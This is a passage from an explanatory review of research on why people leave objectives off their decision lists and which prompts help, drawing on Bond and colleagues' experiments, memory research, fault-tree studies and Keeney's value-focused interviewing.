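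Wyss and colleagues suggest another explanation for their high figure: there is a well-established idea of what good childbirth care involves, so its goals are easier to think of than those of other decisions. This is plausible, since two thirds of the participants were professionals with 3 to 35 years of experience. But the study cannot separate the effect of this shared idea from that of the lenient scoring.

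Despite their familiarity with the subject, four of the 21 participants wrote nothing about avoiding complications for the mother, and five wrote nothing about avoiding them for the newborn. On average, the group rated these two goals as the most important.

Wyss and colleagues also found no significant difference in importance between the goals people had produced themselves and those they had recognized, which averaged 3.17 and 2.80 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is weak evidence that the two kinds mattered equally, because with 21 participants the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. As a proportion of the scale, the gap is slightly larger than the one in the student internship study, where it was statistically reliable.

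The studies also differed in whose objectives they asked about. The students listed what mattered to them personally. The maternity participants wrote down goals important to themselves or to other people involved, and most of the Seagate interview was about the company. Someone can list an objective on behalf of a company or a patient without personally wanting it, and can leave it out for reasons unrelated to memory, such as thinking it is somebody else's job.

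### How many people to ask

An obvious remedy for incomplete lists is to combine several people's. In Keeney's table, the average executive supplied 14 of the 39 objectives. Three executives picked at random would cover about 28 between them, six about 35, and nine about 38. The last few objectives take more executives to cover because only one or two people thought of each.

Haag and colleagues report similar numbers for wastewater planning. Participants generated 30 to 38 distinct objectives for each of the five decisions, and five to nine people were enough to produce them all. The master list must have helped, since an objective is counted as soon as one person ticks it. People working from the same printed list will run out of new items sooner than people working from memory.

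LaNoue, Gentsch and colleagues, in *Eliciting patient-important outcomes through group brainstorming*, tested pooling people's ideas without a master list. They asked 52 people with diabetes in Philadelphia what patients hope to improve or make happen when they seek care. The participants met in three groups, one of 24 and two of 14, and each group continued until nobody had anything new to add. People contributed only about three to five ideas each, but together the groups produced 38 distinct outcomes.

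No group found all 38 outcomes. The largest found 87% and the other two 76% and 63%, while any two groups together found more than 90%. So a group can run out of ideas well before it has covered everything that similar people would mention. The third group still added new outcomes, and a fourth might have too, which would have lowered these percentages.

The group setting seems to have helped. In a larger project, the same team interviewed 89 patients individually about the same subject. LaNoue and colleagues report that any two of the group sessions produced more outcomes than all 89 interviews. The count of 38 also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They merged "get information on weight loss" and "understand how to handle weight gain" into one outcome about controlling weight, and settled disagreements about what to merge by a vote that included patients.

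The maternity study gives the most optimistic estimate. Wyss and colleagues calculate that between two and six participants would have been enough to find all eight goals. They check this with a formula from research on software testing:

identified(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

Here N is the total number of goals, λ is the share of them that the average person identifies, and i is the number of people. With λ at 67.3%, two people should find 89.3% of the goals, because each has a 32.7% chance of missing any given goal and 1 − 0.327² = 0.893. Six people should find 99.9%.

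The formula assumes that every goal is equally easy to think of, but the study's data contradict this. All 21 participants mentioned the psychosocial experience of care, while only one mentioned physical strain on staff. Six participants chosen at random would have a 29% chance of including that person, so six interviews would reliably be enough only if the researcher already knew whom to choose. A researcher who interviewed her last would have needed all 21.

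It therefore matters who takes part, as well as how many. In *Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, Aubert, McConville and colleagues (2022) drew on the earlier Swiss work to design a card game to help groups generate objectives for wastewater decisions. They would invite the municipal authorities in charge, regulators, local consultants, residents' representatives and environmental associations. Participants should also speak for the interests of people who are absent.

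Pooling produces a good list for the group, but it does not show which objectives each member holds. To find out, someone has to use the pooled list as a master list, by showing it to each member and asking which objectives they hold.

A pooled list can also grow too long. Marttunen and colleagues point out that public planning tends to have too many objectives, although individuals list too few. Specialists describe their own field in great detail, and some stakeholders add objectives that favor the alternative they already prefer. Analysts may keep items they could justify removing because they want to respect everyone's concerns.

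People may not use all the objectives on a long list. *Practical decision analysis for value-focused planning of wastewater infrastructures*, a project page from the Swiss water research institute Eawag, summarizes a related study of a decision about merging regional wastewater systems. Researchers modeled the preferences of four stakeholders and compared eleven alternatives. The stakeholders' preferences in the actual decision partly differed from the model's proposals, and simpler models with only a few objectives could explain their choices. The researchers suggest that the stakeholders may have used mental shortcuts. Some objectives in the full model may also never have mattered much to them.

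## Why people miss their own objectives

The apartment hunter described earlier left two kinds of gaps in her list. She wrote "low rent" and "small deposit" under cost but forgot heating bills and the agency fee, and she wrote nothing under flexibility. In their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues propose that people leave the first kind of gap when they think too shallowly about the areas they consider, and the second when they think too narrowly to consider some areas at all.

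The cause affects which help is likely to work. Someone who stopped too soon may only need a push to continue. But a person who never thought about flexibility could list costs for another ten minutes and still miss it, and would do better with a hint about other kinds of objectives to consider.

The paper sometimes uses "shallow" to mean missing objectives within a category and sometimes to mean not trying very hard. Lack of effort can also make people miss whole categories, so evidence of it is little help in predicting which objectives they will leave out.

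### What students said about their own lists

To find out why people miss objectives, Bond and colleagues first gave a short survey to 94 students at a large university in the southern United States. The students imagined buying a poster for their room from a website that sold thousands. They listed their objectives and ticked objectives on a master list, as in the 2008 studies. They had no time limit, and the master list had 36 items, such as "matches room décor" and "lifts my mood". On the last page, the researchers told them that people are often surprised by how many objectives they fail to list, and asked if they knew why they had missed any of theirs.

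Ten students didn't answer and six said their lists were complete. Of the other 78, 36% gave explanations that the researchers classed as shallow thinking, such as "not thinking it through". Another 49% gave explanations classed as narrow thinking, such as "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". The remaining 15% couldn't put their objectives into words, thought listing them was unnecessary, or hadn't understood the task.

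The question was leading because it told students that missing objectives was normal and invited them to explain it. The researchers also devised the two classes after reading the answers, and some answers could belong to either. For example, they counted "didn't think about the obvious things" as narrow, but it would fit just as well under shallow. The split between 36% and 49% is therefore rough.

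It is also unclear how much people can know about why something failed to come to mind. A student can remember spending 30 seconds on the list, or see that every objective on it was about the picture and none about the price, but can't observe why price never came up. Koriat (1993) studied the "feeling of knowing", the sense that one knows something one can't yet recall, and argued that people infer it from whatever comes to mind while they are searching, not from a direct view into memory. If people judge their lists of objectives in the same way, an objective that never came to mind can't make the list feel incomplete.

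The students' explanations are still useful as hypotheses. Bond and colleagues tested them by returning to the lists from their 2008 studies.

### The random-generation model

For each of the three studies, the researchers sorted the items on the master list into four categories. The categories for internships were tangible benefits, professional skills, later job offers and psychological benefits. The researchers then ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had listed unaided in each, from most to least.

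They compared the results with what they called a random-generation model. The model assumes that categories play no part in what people think of, so a student should have the same self-generated share in every category:

predicted number in a category = objectives ticked in that category × (all self-generated objectives / all objectives ticked)

Suppose a student choosing a business school ticks 14 objectives and has already written down six of them. The self-generated share is 6/14, or 43%. The student ticked four objectives about careers, so the model predicts 4 × 6/14 = 1.7 of those to be self-generated.

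| Category | Ticked | Self-generated | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 4 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Teaching | 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Location | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Cost | 3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 6.0 |

This student wrote down more career objectives than the model predicts and fewer cost objectives. Bond and colleagues found the same pattern on average. In the first study, students had generated 2.60 objectives in their best-covered category, against a prediction of 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst-covered category, against a prediction of 1.36. Both differences were far too large to be chance if the predictions were right, and the pattern recurred in the other two studies. (In the corrected version of the paper by Bond and colleagues, the heading over these results reads "Dissertation", but the statistics are for 62 people, which matches the business-school study.)

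The researchers concluded that students had thought too narrowly. They also concluded that students had thought too shallowly, because even in their best category they generated far fewer objectives than they ticked. The predictions imply that students ticked roughly 4.2 objectives in that category and had failed to generate nearly 40% of them. This gap is good evidence that narrow thinking can't be the whole explanation.

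### How much of the gap is chance?

The case for narrow thinking is weakened because the researchers ranked the categories after seeing how many objectives each student had written in them. Ranking produces a gap between the top and bottom categories even when the differences are due to chance. If someone rolls four fair dice and sorts them from highest to lowest, the highest will average about 5.2 and the lowest about 1.8, although each die has an expected value of 3.5. A gap between the ranked categories therefore doesn't by itself show that students were thinking narrowly.

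The random-generation model does not account for this. It predicts what a category should contain on average, but the researchers compared that average with whichever category was largest.

The student in the example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose categories have no influence and any six of the 14 objectives are equally likely to come to mind. There are 3,003 possible sets of six. The category with the most objectives in the set has two in 1,656 of these sets, three in 1,257 and four in 90, an average of 2.48. The category with the fewest has an average of 0.57, and at least one category has none in 1,287 of the sets.

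| | Best-covered category | Worst-covered category |
|---|---|---|
| What students generated | 2.60 | 0.58 |
| Prediction by Bond and colleagues | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| Chance, then ranking (categories of 4, 4, 3 and 3) | 2.48 | 0.57 |
| Chance, then ranking (categories of 5, 4, 3 and 2) | 2.64 | 0.48 |

Chance and ranking together nearly reproduce the students' results. If the ticked objectives are less evenly divided, as in the last row, chance produces a slightly wider gap than the real one. The example uses whole numbers near the averages Bond and colleagues reported for that study, but the division into categories is invented. Real students also varied in how much they wrote and ticked. An exact test would randomly pick as many of each student's ticked objectives as the student had written, repeat this many times, rank the categories each time and compare the results with what the student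 wrote.

Until someone runs that test, the reanalysis is very weak evidence for narrow thinking. Finding the same pattern in all three studies doesn't strengthen it, because ranking would produce a gap in each of them. The students did neglect whole categories, but people who forget objectives at random will do that too, 43% of the time in the example.

The Swiss wastewater survey doesn't show much clustering either. On average, stakeholders listed 3.3 objectives unaided, and these fell into 2.9 categories. A random draw of three or four objectives from a dozen spread over five categories would also cover nearly three categories.

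### What memory research adds

The better argument that people miss objectives because they think narrowly comes from experiments on memory. When people hear a jumbled list of words and try to recall it, they tend to group the words by category, so remembering one animal leads them to another. Bond and colleagues suggest that thinking of one objective likewise brings related ones to mind, but that moving to a different category takes effort. In their example, managers planning a factory might think of construction time, cost and permits, which are all short-run concerns, and never consider whether the factory could expand later.

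Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested whether category names help people recall what they seem to have forgotten. They analyzed results from 929 high-school students in Toronto, who listened to lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. A category name came before each word or group of words, as in "crimes: treason, theft". To recall the words, half the students got answer sheets with the category names printed on them and half got sheets with only blank numbered lines.

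The category names helped most when there were many categories to remember. With 48 words from 48 categories, they raised average recall by 19.8 words, from about 16 to about 36. With 12 words in three categories, they made no reliable difference, presumably because most students could remember three categories unaided.

When the students who had worked without category names tried again with them, they recalled more words on every list except the one with three categories. Tulving and Pearlstone therefore distinguished between what is available in memory and what is accessible at a given moment. Guessing could not explain the benefit. On one list where the benefit was small, they calculated that lucky guesses would add about 0.16 of a word, while the actual difference was 1.7 words.

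They also concluded that recall involves two separate processes, reaching a category and reaching the items within it, which correspond to narrow and shallow thinking. But the students had heard the words and category names only minutes before, whereas people don't memorize a list of objectives before looking for an apartment. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that people may work out some objectives on the spot from more general knowledge. In that case, the word "flexibility" might give the apartment hunter a new idea rather than remind her of one she already had.

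Other experiments show that people can recall more just by trying again. In a 1966 study by Endel Tulving that Bond and colleagues describe, two groups learned a list of 36 words. One group reread the list after each attempt to recall it. The other group tried to recall it three times before each rereading, yet learned it about as quickly. One likely reason is that people remembered many words on a later attempt that they had missed at first.

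What comes to mind also varies from one attempt to the next. *Control Processes in Remembering* (Koriat, 2000) describes a study in which people recalled a list three times in a row, and only about half of the words came up all three times. In another study, people spent an hour a day trying to name their high-school classmates, and some were still remembering new names after ten hours. Franklin observed much the same about reasons for and against a decision. These results suggest that someone's first list depends partly on luck, that a second attempt should add to it, and that the additions may come slowly. Slow recall would fit the internship students who had a week to think and still missed about half.

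Koriat also explains that a cue works best if it was part of the original experience. People who learned the word "cold" alongside "ground" later recalled it better when prompted with "ground" than with "hot", even though "hot" is more closely associated with "cold". By the same reasoning, someone who came to hate commuting on crowded trains might remember this more easily on a platform than at a desk with a blank sheet of paper. No study described here has tested this with objectives.

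Seeing some items from a set makes it harder to recall the rest, an effect called part-list cueing. A person trying to name the US states, for example, may do worse after seeing ten of them. Examples of objectives may have the same effect. "School ranking" and "school reputation" might remind a student of other objectives, but they might also keep the student thinking about prestige. A category name such as "personal costs" is less likely to have this effect because it names an area without listing any objectives in it. When Bond and colleagues gave MBA students sample objectives, the samples did not help.

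### Fault trees with missing branches

People make a similar mistake when they consider what might go wrong with a machine. Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree, in which each branch is one way for a system to fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 using a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two groups of college students saw shorter versions, each with three of the six main branches removed.

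Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. When branches were missing, "other" should have grown by the number of failures that the full-tree group had assigned to those branches, but it grew much less. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | Where it should have risen | Where it rose |
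|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

With the same branches removed, the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment they should have made, and the students about 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which is a little harsh. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

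The instructions warned everyone that the main branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, but people still treated the short diagram as nearly complete. Someone reading over a partial list of objectives could easily make the same mistake.

People might also make this error because they trust a diagram to show the most important causes, or because they file a missing cause under a branch they can see. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations against the simpler one that missing causes don't come to mind. They concluded that failing to think of the causes was a broad problem, and that ambiguity about where a cause belonged could make it worse.

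### Students who couldn't solve the parking problem

Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied how well people come up with possible actions. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reports an experiment in which students suggested ways to relieve the university's parking shortage. They had as long as they wanted, and the researchers encouraged them to write down every idea, good or bad. Other participants then rated the ideas.

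The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which two or three were good enough to consider seriously. The students' combined list contained 25 such actions, so the typical student thought of only about a tenth of them. As with the Seagate executives, it would be unreasonable to expect one person to match a pooled list.

Some ideas were much easier to think of than others. About two thirds of the students proposed a multistory parking garage, which the student newspaper had been covering heavily. Only 7% proposed the highest-rated idea, improving the local trolley and transit services.

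In a second round of experiments, Gettys's team paid some students up to $1 for each good idea and others 50 cents for each idea, regardless of quality. The students paid for quality did about as well as an unpaid group, and those paid for quantity did somewhat better. All three groups still produced only two or three good ideas on average. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, another report on this research, summarizes the result as no improvement in either quantity or quality. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the students' short lists.

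The students were also unaware of how much they had missed. When the researchers asked how many good solutions they had yet to think of, the median guesses were between 2.5 and 3, but the true number was over 20. Gettys suggests that the same failure of memory causes both errors, because people use what they can recall to estimate how much they have missed. A student who believes only three good ideas remain has little reason to keep looking, even for a dollar each. This may also be why a warning about missing objectives helped the internship students much more than just reviewing their lists.

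## Prompts compared in experiments

In their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues tested several ways to help people list more objectives. They urged people to keep listing, named categories for them to consider, and showed them sample objectives.

All three experiments followed the 2008 procedure, with the prompts coming before the master list. A prompt can therefore be judged by how many objectives people write and by how many relevant ones they still miss. It can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second, because adding objectives that mean much the same thing doesn't make a list more complete.

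### Categories on a second page

The first experiment was about choosing a dissertation topic. Bond and colleagues e-mailed business doctoral students at a large university in the southeastern United States, offering $20 and entry into a prize drawing. Of the 23 who signed up, 20 finished. Fifteen had not yet narrowed their search to a specific topic, and the other five had found a promising one.

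The first page had 25 blank lines. The second page had more blank lines under each of five headings: academic objectives while a student, personal objectives while a student, professional objectives after graduating, personal objectives after graduating, and "other". It also had instructions for the students to consider every heading and add any objectives they had missed.

Students wrote 7.25 objectives on the first page and added 4.5 on the second, an increase of 62%. Only four students added nothing.

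The gain is smaller when measured against the master list. Students ticked 21.9 of its 34 items on average, and 9.6 of these matched something on their first page. The second page added another 2.9, for a total of 12.5, or 57% of what they ticked, so they still missed about 9.4 relevant objectives. On average, each objective on the first page matched 1.3 ticked items, but each one on the second page matched only 0.6 new ones. Some of the additions were presumably more detailed versions of what the student had already written, and others may have matched nothing on the master list.

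About a week later, the students rated the importance of their objectives from 1 to 9. Among the 16 who had added any, the additions averaged 7.3 and the original objectives 7.7. Bond and colleagues call these averages nearly identical. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 16 people the true gap could be as large as 0.9. Even then, the additions would be well above the middle of the scale, so they were not trivial.

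A more serious limitation is that every student got the same second page. The categories may have helped, or the students may have benefited just from having a second chance to think. Bond and colleagues designed the next experiment to separate these two explanations.

### Examples and categories from the start

In the second experiment, 194 students at an MBA orientation program imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school, and 158 of them completed every stage correctly. Each student listed their objectives only once. One group got a page of blank lines. Another got the same page with four sample objectives already filled in: "school reputation", "core marketing quality", "school ranking" and "faculty reputation". A third group got blank lines under the headings professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs and "other".

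| What the page contained | Objectives listed | Relevant objectives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines only | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Four examples | 10.45 (adjusted) | 10.8 |
| Categories | 12.7 | 7.9 |

The figure of 10.45 is the examples group's average after an adjustment for the four objectives that the researchers had printed. The unadjusted average was 12.2, which included all four. Students with a blank page had come up with 2.24 of the four on average. Bond and colleagues assumed that the examples group would have done the same without the examples, so they subtracted only the remaining 1.76.

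After this adjustment, the examples group did not list reliably more objectives than the students with a blank page. The examples group also missed about three more relevant objectives than either of the other groups. Bond and colleagues attribute this to part-list cueing, meaning that the printed examples may have made other objectives harder to recall.

Some of the difference may come from how the students did the matching. Bond and colleagues do not say whether someone who ticked "school ranking" on the master list could match it to the example printed on the first page. If students could match only what they had written themselves, "school ranking" would count as missed for everyone in the examples group who ticked it, including those who would have thought of it unaided. Counting 2.24 more objectives as missed for this reason would raise 7.9 to about 10.1, most of the way to 10.8. If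 students did match ticked items to the printed examples, the examples group missed more even though they could match objectives they had not had to think of, and the difference understates the harm the examples did.

The lengths of the lists don't fit the idea that examples make other objectives harder to recall. Not counting the four examples, the students who saw them wrote about 8.2 objectives, and the students with a blank page wrote about 7. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few examples do not make lists more complete, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

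Students given categories listed 3.5 more objectives than students with a blank page but missed just as many, 7.9. The researchers attribute this to the categories making people more specific. A student with a blank page might write "keep the cost down", while a student who sees separate headings for professional and personal costs might write "low tuition", "little lost salary" and "cheap housing". If the master list has a single item about cost, those three objectives count as one match.

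Categories may also have helped slightly in a way the table doesn't show. Students ticked 18 items on average. Bond and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups but do not report each group's average. If students with categories ticked 19 items and those with a blank page ticked 17, 7.9 omissions in each group would mean that students with categories had listed 58% of their relevant objectives, compared with 54% for those with a blank page.

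In their abstract, Bond and colleagues include category names among the prompts that increased the number of objectives without affecting their quality. This is true of the lists people wrote, but in this experiment the longer lists had just as many omissions. In the Swiss wastewater survey by Haag and colleagues, category cues did not even substantially lengthen stakeholders' lists.

### Six ways of asking again

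In the third and largest experiment, 295 students in an MBA decision-making class listed their objectives for a summer internship as an online course assignment. Their first lists averaged 6.39 objectives. The researchers then randomly assigned each student one of six prompts, with 12 lines for adding objectives.

The simplest prompt asked students to review their lists and add anything they had missed. In the other five prompts, students first read that people "typically list less than 50% of their significant objectives" on the first attempt, that the objectives they miss are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort. They were then asked to think a little more deeply. One of these five groups could add as many objectives as they liked. Three groups had targets of at least three, six and nine more, respectively. The last group had no target but was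 given four categories: tangible benefits, intangible benefits, professional skills and attractiveness to employers.

| Prompt | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any | Average among those who added any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple review | 0.55 | 20% | 2.75 |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% | 3.16 |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% | 3.56 |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% | 4.15 |
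| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% | 5.62 |
| Warning and categories | 3.56 | 81% | 4.37 |

The simple review gave students a second look at their lists with no other help, and it did very little. Four out of five left their lists unchanged. Bond and colleagues compare asking twice to a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler, which found that the average of two numerical guesses by the same person was more accurate than either guess alone. The comparison is loose, because averaging two guesses partly cancels out their errors, while a second look at a list helps only if the person starts searching again, and most of these students didn't.

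The warning worked far better than a simple review, and nearly all of the improvement came from getting more people to add something. Among students who added any objectives, those who were warned added only slightly more than those who weren't. These two groups are not quite comparable, because the few students who responded to a simple review were probably the most conscientious. But the pattern suggests that most people can find about three more objectives once they believe there are more to find.

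The passage called a "warning" includes a statistic, a claim that the missing objectives are important, encouragement, and a request to think harder. The experiment tested these together, so any one of them might have produced most of the effect. The setting may also have contributed, because students who read in a homework assignment that most people miss half of their objectives may feel that they are expected to write something.

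Bond and colleagues added targets for the number of objectives because research on motivation had found that people often perform better with a specific goal that is hard but attainable. A target of three was barely better than the warning alone, but across the three groups, each extra objective requested led students to add about 0.3 more. Students with a target of nine added 2.1 more objectives than students who had only the warning.

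Adding categories to the warning increased its effect by 0.79 objectives, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is some evidence that the internship students' thinking had been too shallow more than too narrow, because they could find more objectives without being told where to look.

After the disappointing result for categories in the second experiment, Bond and colleagues inferred that the doctoral students in the dissertation experiment had succeeded partly because they had a second chance. But a second chance alone added only about half an objective for the internship students, so it is unlikely to account for most of the 4.5 objectives that the doctoral students added.

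One possible explanation is that categories and warnings have much the same effect, which is to show people that their lists are incomplete. A student who has written nothing about life after graduation can see the omission when a heading for it appears with empty lines underneath. If so, categories on a second page should help a great deal without a warning and only a little with one, which is what happened. A proper test would need a group that gets categories on the second page and no warning. Part of the difference could also arise because the doctoral students had volunteered to think about a decision they were facing, while the internship students were doing coursework.

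### Could a target produce filler?

Asking students for a set number of additional objectives, such as nine, did not seem to produce mostly filler. The objectives they added were about as important as the ones on their first lists. Across all six prompts, the original objectives had an average importance of 7.28 out of 9, and the added ones averaged 7.23. Bond and colleagues also checked each of the five prompts that included the warning separately and found no reliable difference for any of them.

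After the simple review, the added objectives rated higher than the original ones (8.41 against 7.37). But this comparison involved only six students according to the paper's text, or eight as calculated from the percentages in its table. These students may have added an objective only when they noticed a serious omission.

The ratings may overstate how important the added objectives were, because students rated only the items they had ticked on the master list. An added objective that matched nothing on the list would not have received a rating, and filler is probably less likely to match than a sincere objective. The ratings also would not reveal repetition. If a student had written "good pay" and then added "high salary" to reach the target, both would match the same important item.

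Students asked for at least nine more objectives added fewer than five on average, although they could easily have invented a few more to pad their lists. Together with the ratings, this makes it likely that most of the additions were sincere. It is less clear how many were new, because the doctoral students' additions overlapped a good deal with what they had already written.

### What people still missed

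None of the prompts came close to producing a complete list. The doctoral students missed about 43% of their relevant objectives even after using the categories. Bond and colleagues do not report how many objectives the internship students missed after each prompt, but they say a prepared list of about 30 items helped people identify many more objectives even after the most effective prompts.

The effect of the best prompt, the target of nine, can be roughly estimated. In the 2008 study by Bond and colleagues, internship students without help covered 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they ticked on a master list of the same length. If similar students then added 4.87 objectives, and each addition covered as many new items as the doctoral students' additions did, they would cover about three more items, for a total of about 10 out of 15. The prompt would then have recovered a little over a third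 of the items they had missed.

### Other questions, and prompts that adapt

Bond and colleagues varied how hard they pushed people but asked much the same question each time. Software designers, who need to find out what users want from a new system, have compared different sets of questions. In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) tested three sets: "who", "what", "when", "where", "how" and "why" questions; questions based on a theory of how people organize knowledge; and questions based on their own model of how people state requirements. The third set produced the most requirements. The wording of the questions therefore seems to matter as well as the push to continue, although a longer list is not necessarily more complete, as the experiment with business-school categories showed.

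A prompt can also depend on what the person has already written. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built a conversational AI agent that uses such prompts. People first write about a major life decision until they have nothing more to add. The agent then sorts their thoughts into three main categories. Internal thoughts include feelings and values, external thoughts include practical constraints and other people's views, and the third category draws on past experience. The agent scores each category by counting the thoughts and their supporting details. Someone who has written four thoughts about money, each with one supporting detail, and one thought about their feelings with no supporting detail would score 8 for external and 1 for internal. To broaden the conversation, the agent asks about a category with a low score. At other times it asks the person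 to say more about a thought they have barely developed.

The researchers randomly assigned 128 people to this agent or to one with the same language model and aims but no tally. People who used the first agent mixed emotional, intuitive and analytical language more evenly in their writing, and they felt better supported in considering all sides of their decision. But the researchers did not count objectives, so their results can't show whether the agent would do better than a printed page of categories.

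A prompt like this assumes that if a category has little in it, the person has overlooked it. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) checked that assumption in a follow-up with 62 people. Whenever the agent was about to change direction, it first described the imbalance it had found and asked the person why it might be there. The researchers sorted the 232 answers into nine types. In the most common type, 27.6% of answers, people said they had deliberately chosen what to focus on. Another 11.2% pointed to the nature of the decision, such as needing a job to pay bills. In 6.9% of cases people had no idea why, and in 3.9% they disputed the agent's description.

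These percentages are approximate, because one researcher sorted the answers and four language models that repeated the task agreed with her only moderately. People may also call an omission deliberate because it was just pointed out to them. But some surely did leave an objective out on purpose, so a person who uses categories can leave one empty.

### A recommended order for one person

Bond and colleagues end their paper with advice. For someone making a personal decision, it amounts to five steps:

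1. Write a list alone, before asking anyone for help or looking at anyone else's objectives.
2. Go back to the list, assume that it is incomplete, and try to roughly double it.
3. Choose two or more broad categories, such as short-term and long-term or personal and professional, and look for missing objectives in each.
4. Consider the pros and cons of specific alternatives, talk to friends or to people facing the same decision, and keep adding objectives as they come to mind.
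5. Look at a prepared list last, if one exists. For a purchase, this could be a consumer magazine or a comparison website.

The advice to double the list follows from the finding that people typically write down 30% to 50% of their relevant objectives at first. This target is ambitious, because the internship students asked for at least six more objectives, which would have nearly doubled their lists, lengthened them by about 60%.

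Nobody has tested the five steps as a sequence. The second step has the strongest experimental support, while the advice to talk to friends is based on common sense. The last step may well add the most objectives, since the master list was the only form of help that made a large difference in the Swiss survey.

Bond and colleagues still put the prepared list last. They think trying alone first shows people how difficult the task is and how much they have left out. They also worry that seeing others' objectives first will distract people from their own. Haag and colleagues recommend the same order for public planning, and point out that people can write a list and then read a prepared one without a facilitator.

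The person doesn't have to score the alternatives on every objective in the finished list. Bond and colleagues imagine a decision with 30 objectives, of which 19 help generate alternatives, eight help rule out the obviously inferior ones, and five go into the formal comparison of the rest.

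## Value-focused interviews and their effect on options

Unlike a printed prompt, an interview lets an analyst follow up on a person's answers. Keeney developed a way of interviewing people about their objectives and used it with the Seagate executives. His article for petroleum engineers describes its four steps. The person first writes a wish list of everything they hope to achieve from the decision, and then tries to double the list. Next, they answer questions that approach the decision from different angles. Finally, they explain why they care about each item.

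Keeney warns that people often think they have finished the wish list within 15 minutes when they definitely haven't. He also says the process can be tedious to do alone and gives better results when someone experienced asks the questions.

### Ten ways to ask

Aubert and colleagues, who designed the wastewater card game, list ten techniques that Keeney published in 1996. An analyst helping someone choose between two jobs could turn them into questions like these:

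| Technique | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Wish list | If you could have any job at all, what would you want from it? |
| Good and bad alternatives | What is the worst job you could be offered, and what makes it so bad? |
| Problems and shortcomings | What is wrong with the job you have now? |
| Consequences | What could happen in the first year that would make you regret taking the job? |
| Goals, constraints and guidelines | You say you won't work weekends. Why not? |
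| Other people's perspectives | What would your partner want you to think about? |
| Strategic objectives | What do you want from your working life as a whole? |
| Generic objectives | Have you thought about money, health, family and learning? |
| Structuring objectives | Why does a short commute matter to you? |
| Measuring objectives | How would you tell that one job is more secure than another? |

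Keeney advises using some of these techniques until the same objectives have come up several times. The questions overlap, but duplicate objectives are easy to spot.

Asking about a constraint can reveal the objective behind it. Someone who refuses to work weekends may want more time with their children. A job with short weekdays and an occasional Saturday shift might suit them better than one with free weekends and late evening work. If the analyst had written down only "no weekends", the person would not have considered the job with Saturday shifts.

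Questions about problems may work for a different reason. Asking someone what is wrong with their current job reminds them of specific experiences, such as commuting on a crowded train, and cues from the original experience tend to be the most effective at prompting recall.

Value-focused thinking includes questions about alternatives. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney wrote that going back and forth between values and alternatives is useful as long as values come first. For example, the analyst asks about a terrible job to find out what the person dislikes about it, whether or not anyone has offered them that job.

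In a later version of the method, people also describe their feelings about the decision and consider what they might regret, according to the Alliance for Decision Education's *Your Decisions, Llama-Powered Cement Mixers, and the Lever to Ultimate Freedom*.

People leave some objectives off the list because they don't want to admit to them. The summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* reports that Keeney devotes part of a chapter to objectives that people hide on purpose because discussing them in public would be counterproductive. A manager who wants to protect their own department from cuts already knows it, so a memory aid won't get them to say it in a meeting. Keeney recommends that people at least acknowledge such objectives privately.

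Most of these techniques come from Keeney's work with clients and have little experimental support. In the Swiss wastewater survey, Haag and colleagues tested two of them, generic categories and other people's perspectives, and neither made people's lists much longer. An interviewer may get more out of the same questions than an online form because they can notice a vague answer and ask again. To test this fairly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to an interview or a written prompt of the same length, then count how many objectives on a master list each group missed.

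### Asking why

The last step of the interview separates means objectives from fundamental ones. For each objective, the analyst asks why it matters. If the answer is another objective, the first is a means to the second, and the analyst then asks why the second matters.

Keeney's pipeline example shows how far this can lead. Suppose an engineer wants the builders to follow authorized safety procedures. Asked why, the engineer says that this ensures quality construction, which matters because it reduces accidents once the pipeline is running. The engineer then has several reasons for wanting fewer accidents, so the chain branches:

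- Fewer accidents → less loss of life
- Fewer accidents → less environmental damage
- Fewer accidents → more time in operation → lower repair costs and higher revenue

The engineer began with one rule for builders and arrived at four fundamental objectives: protecting life, protecting the environment, limiting costs and earning revenue. All four could have been missing from the original list, so asking "why" can uncover missing objectives as well as sort the ones already there.

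The analyst can find alternatives by reversing the question. Once "minimize loss of life" is on the list, they can ask how else to achieve it. The engineer might then suggest a route farther from houses, an idea unlikely to come up if the analyst asked only how to follow safety procedures.

Asking why each objective matters has to stop somewhere, because if the questions continue for long enough, every objective becomes a means to a good life. *Academic coaching and decision analysis*, a guide to choosing an academic career, gives a higher salary as an example of a means objective and buying a house as an example of a fundamental one. But one could also ask why the house matters, and the answer might be security or a place to raise children.

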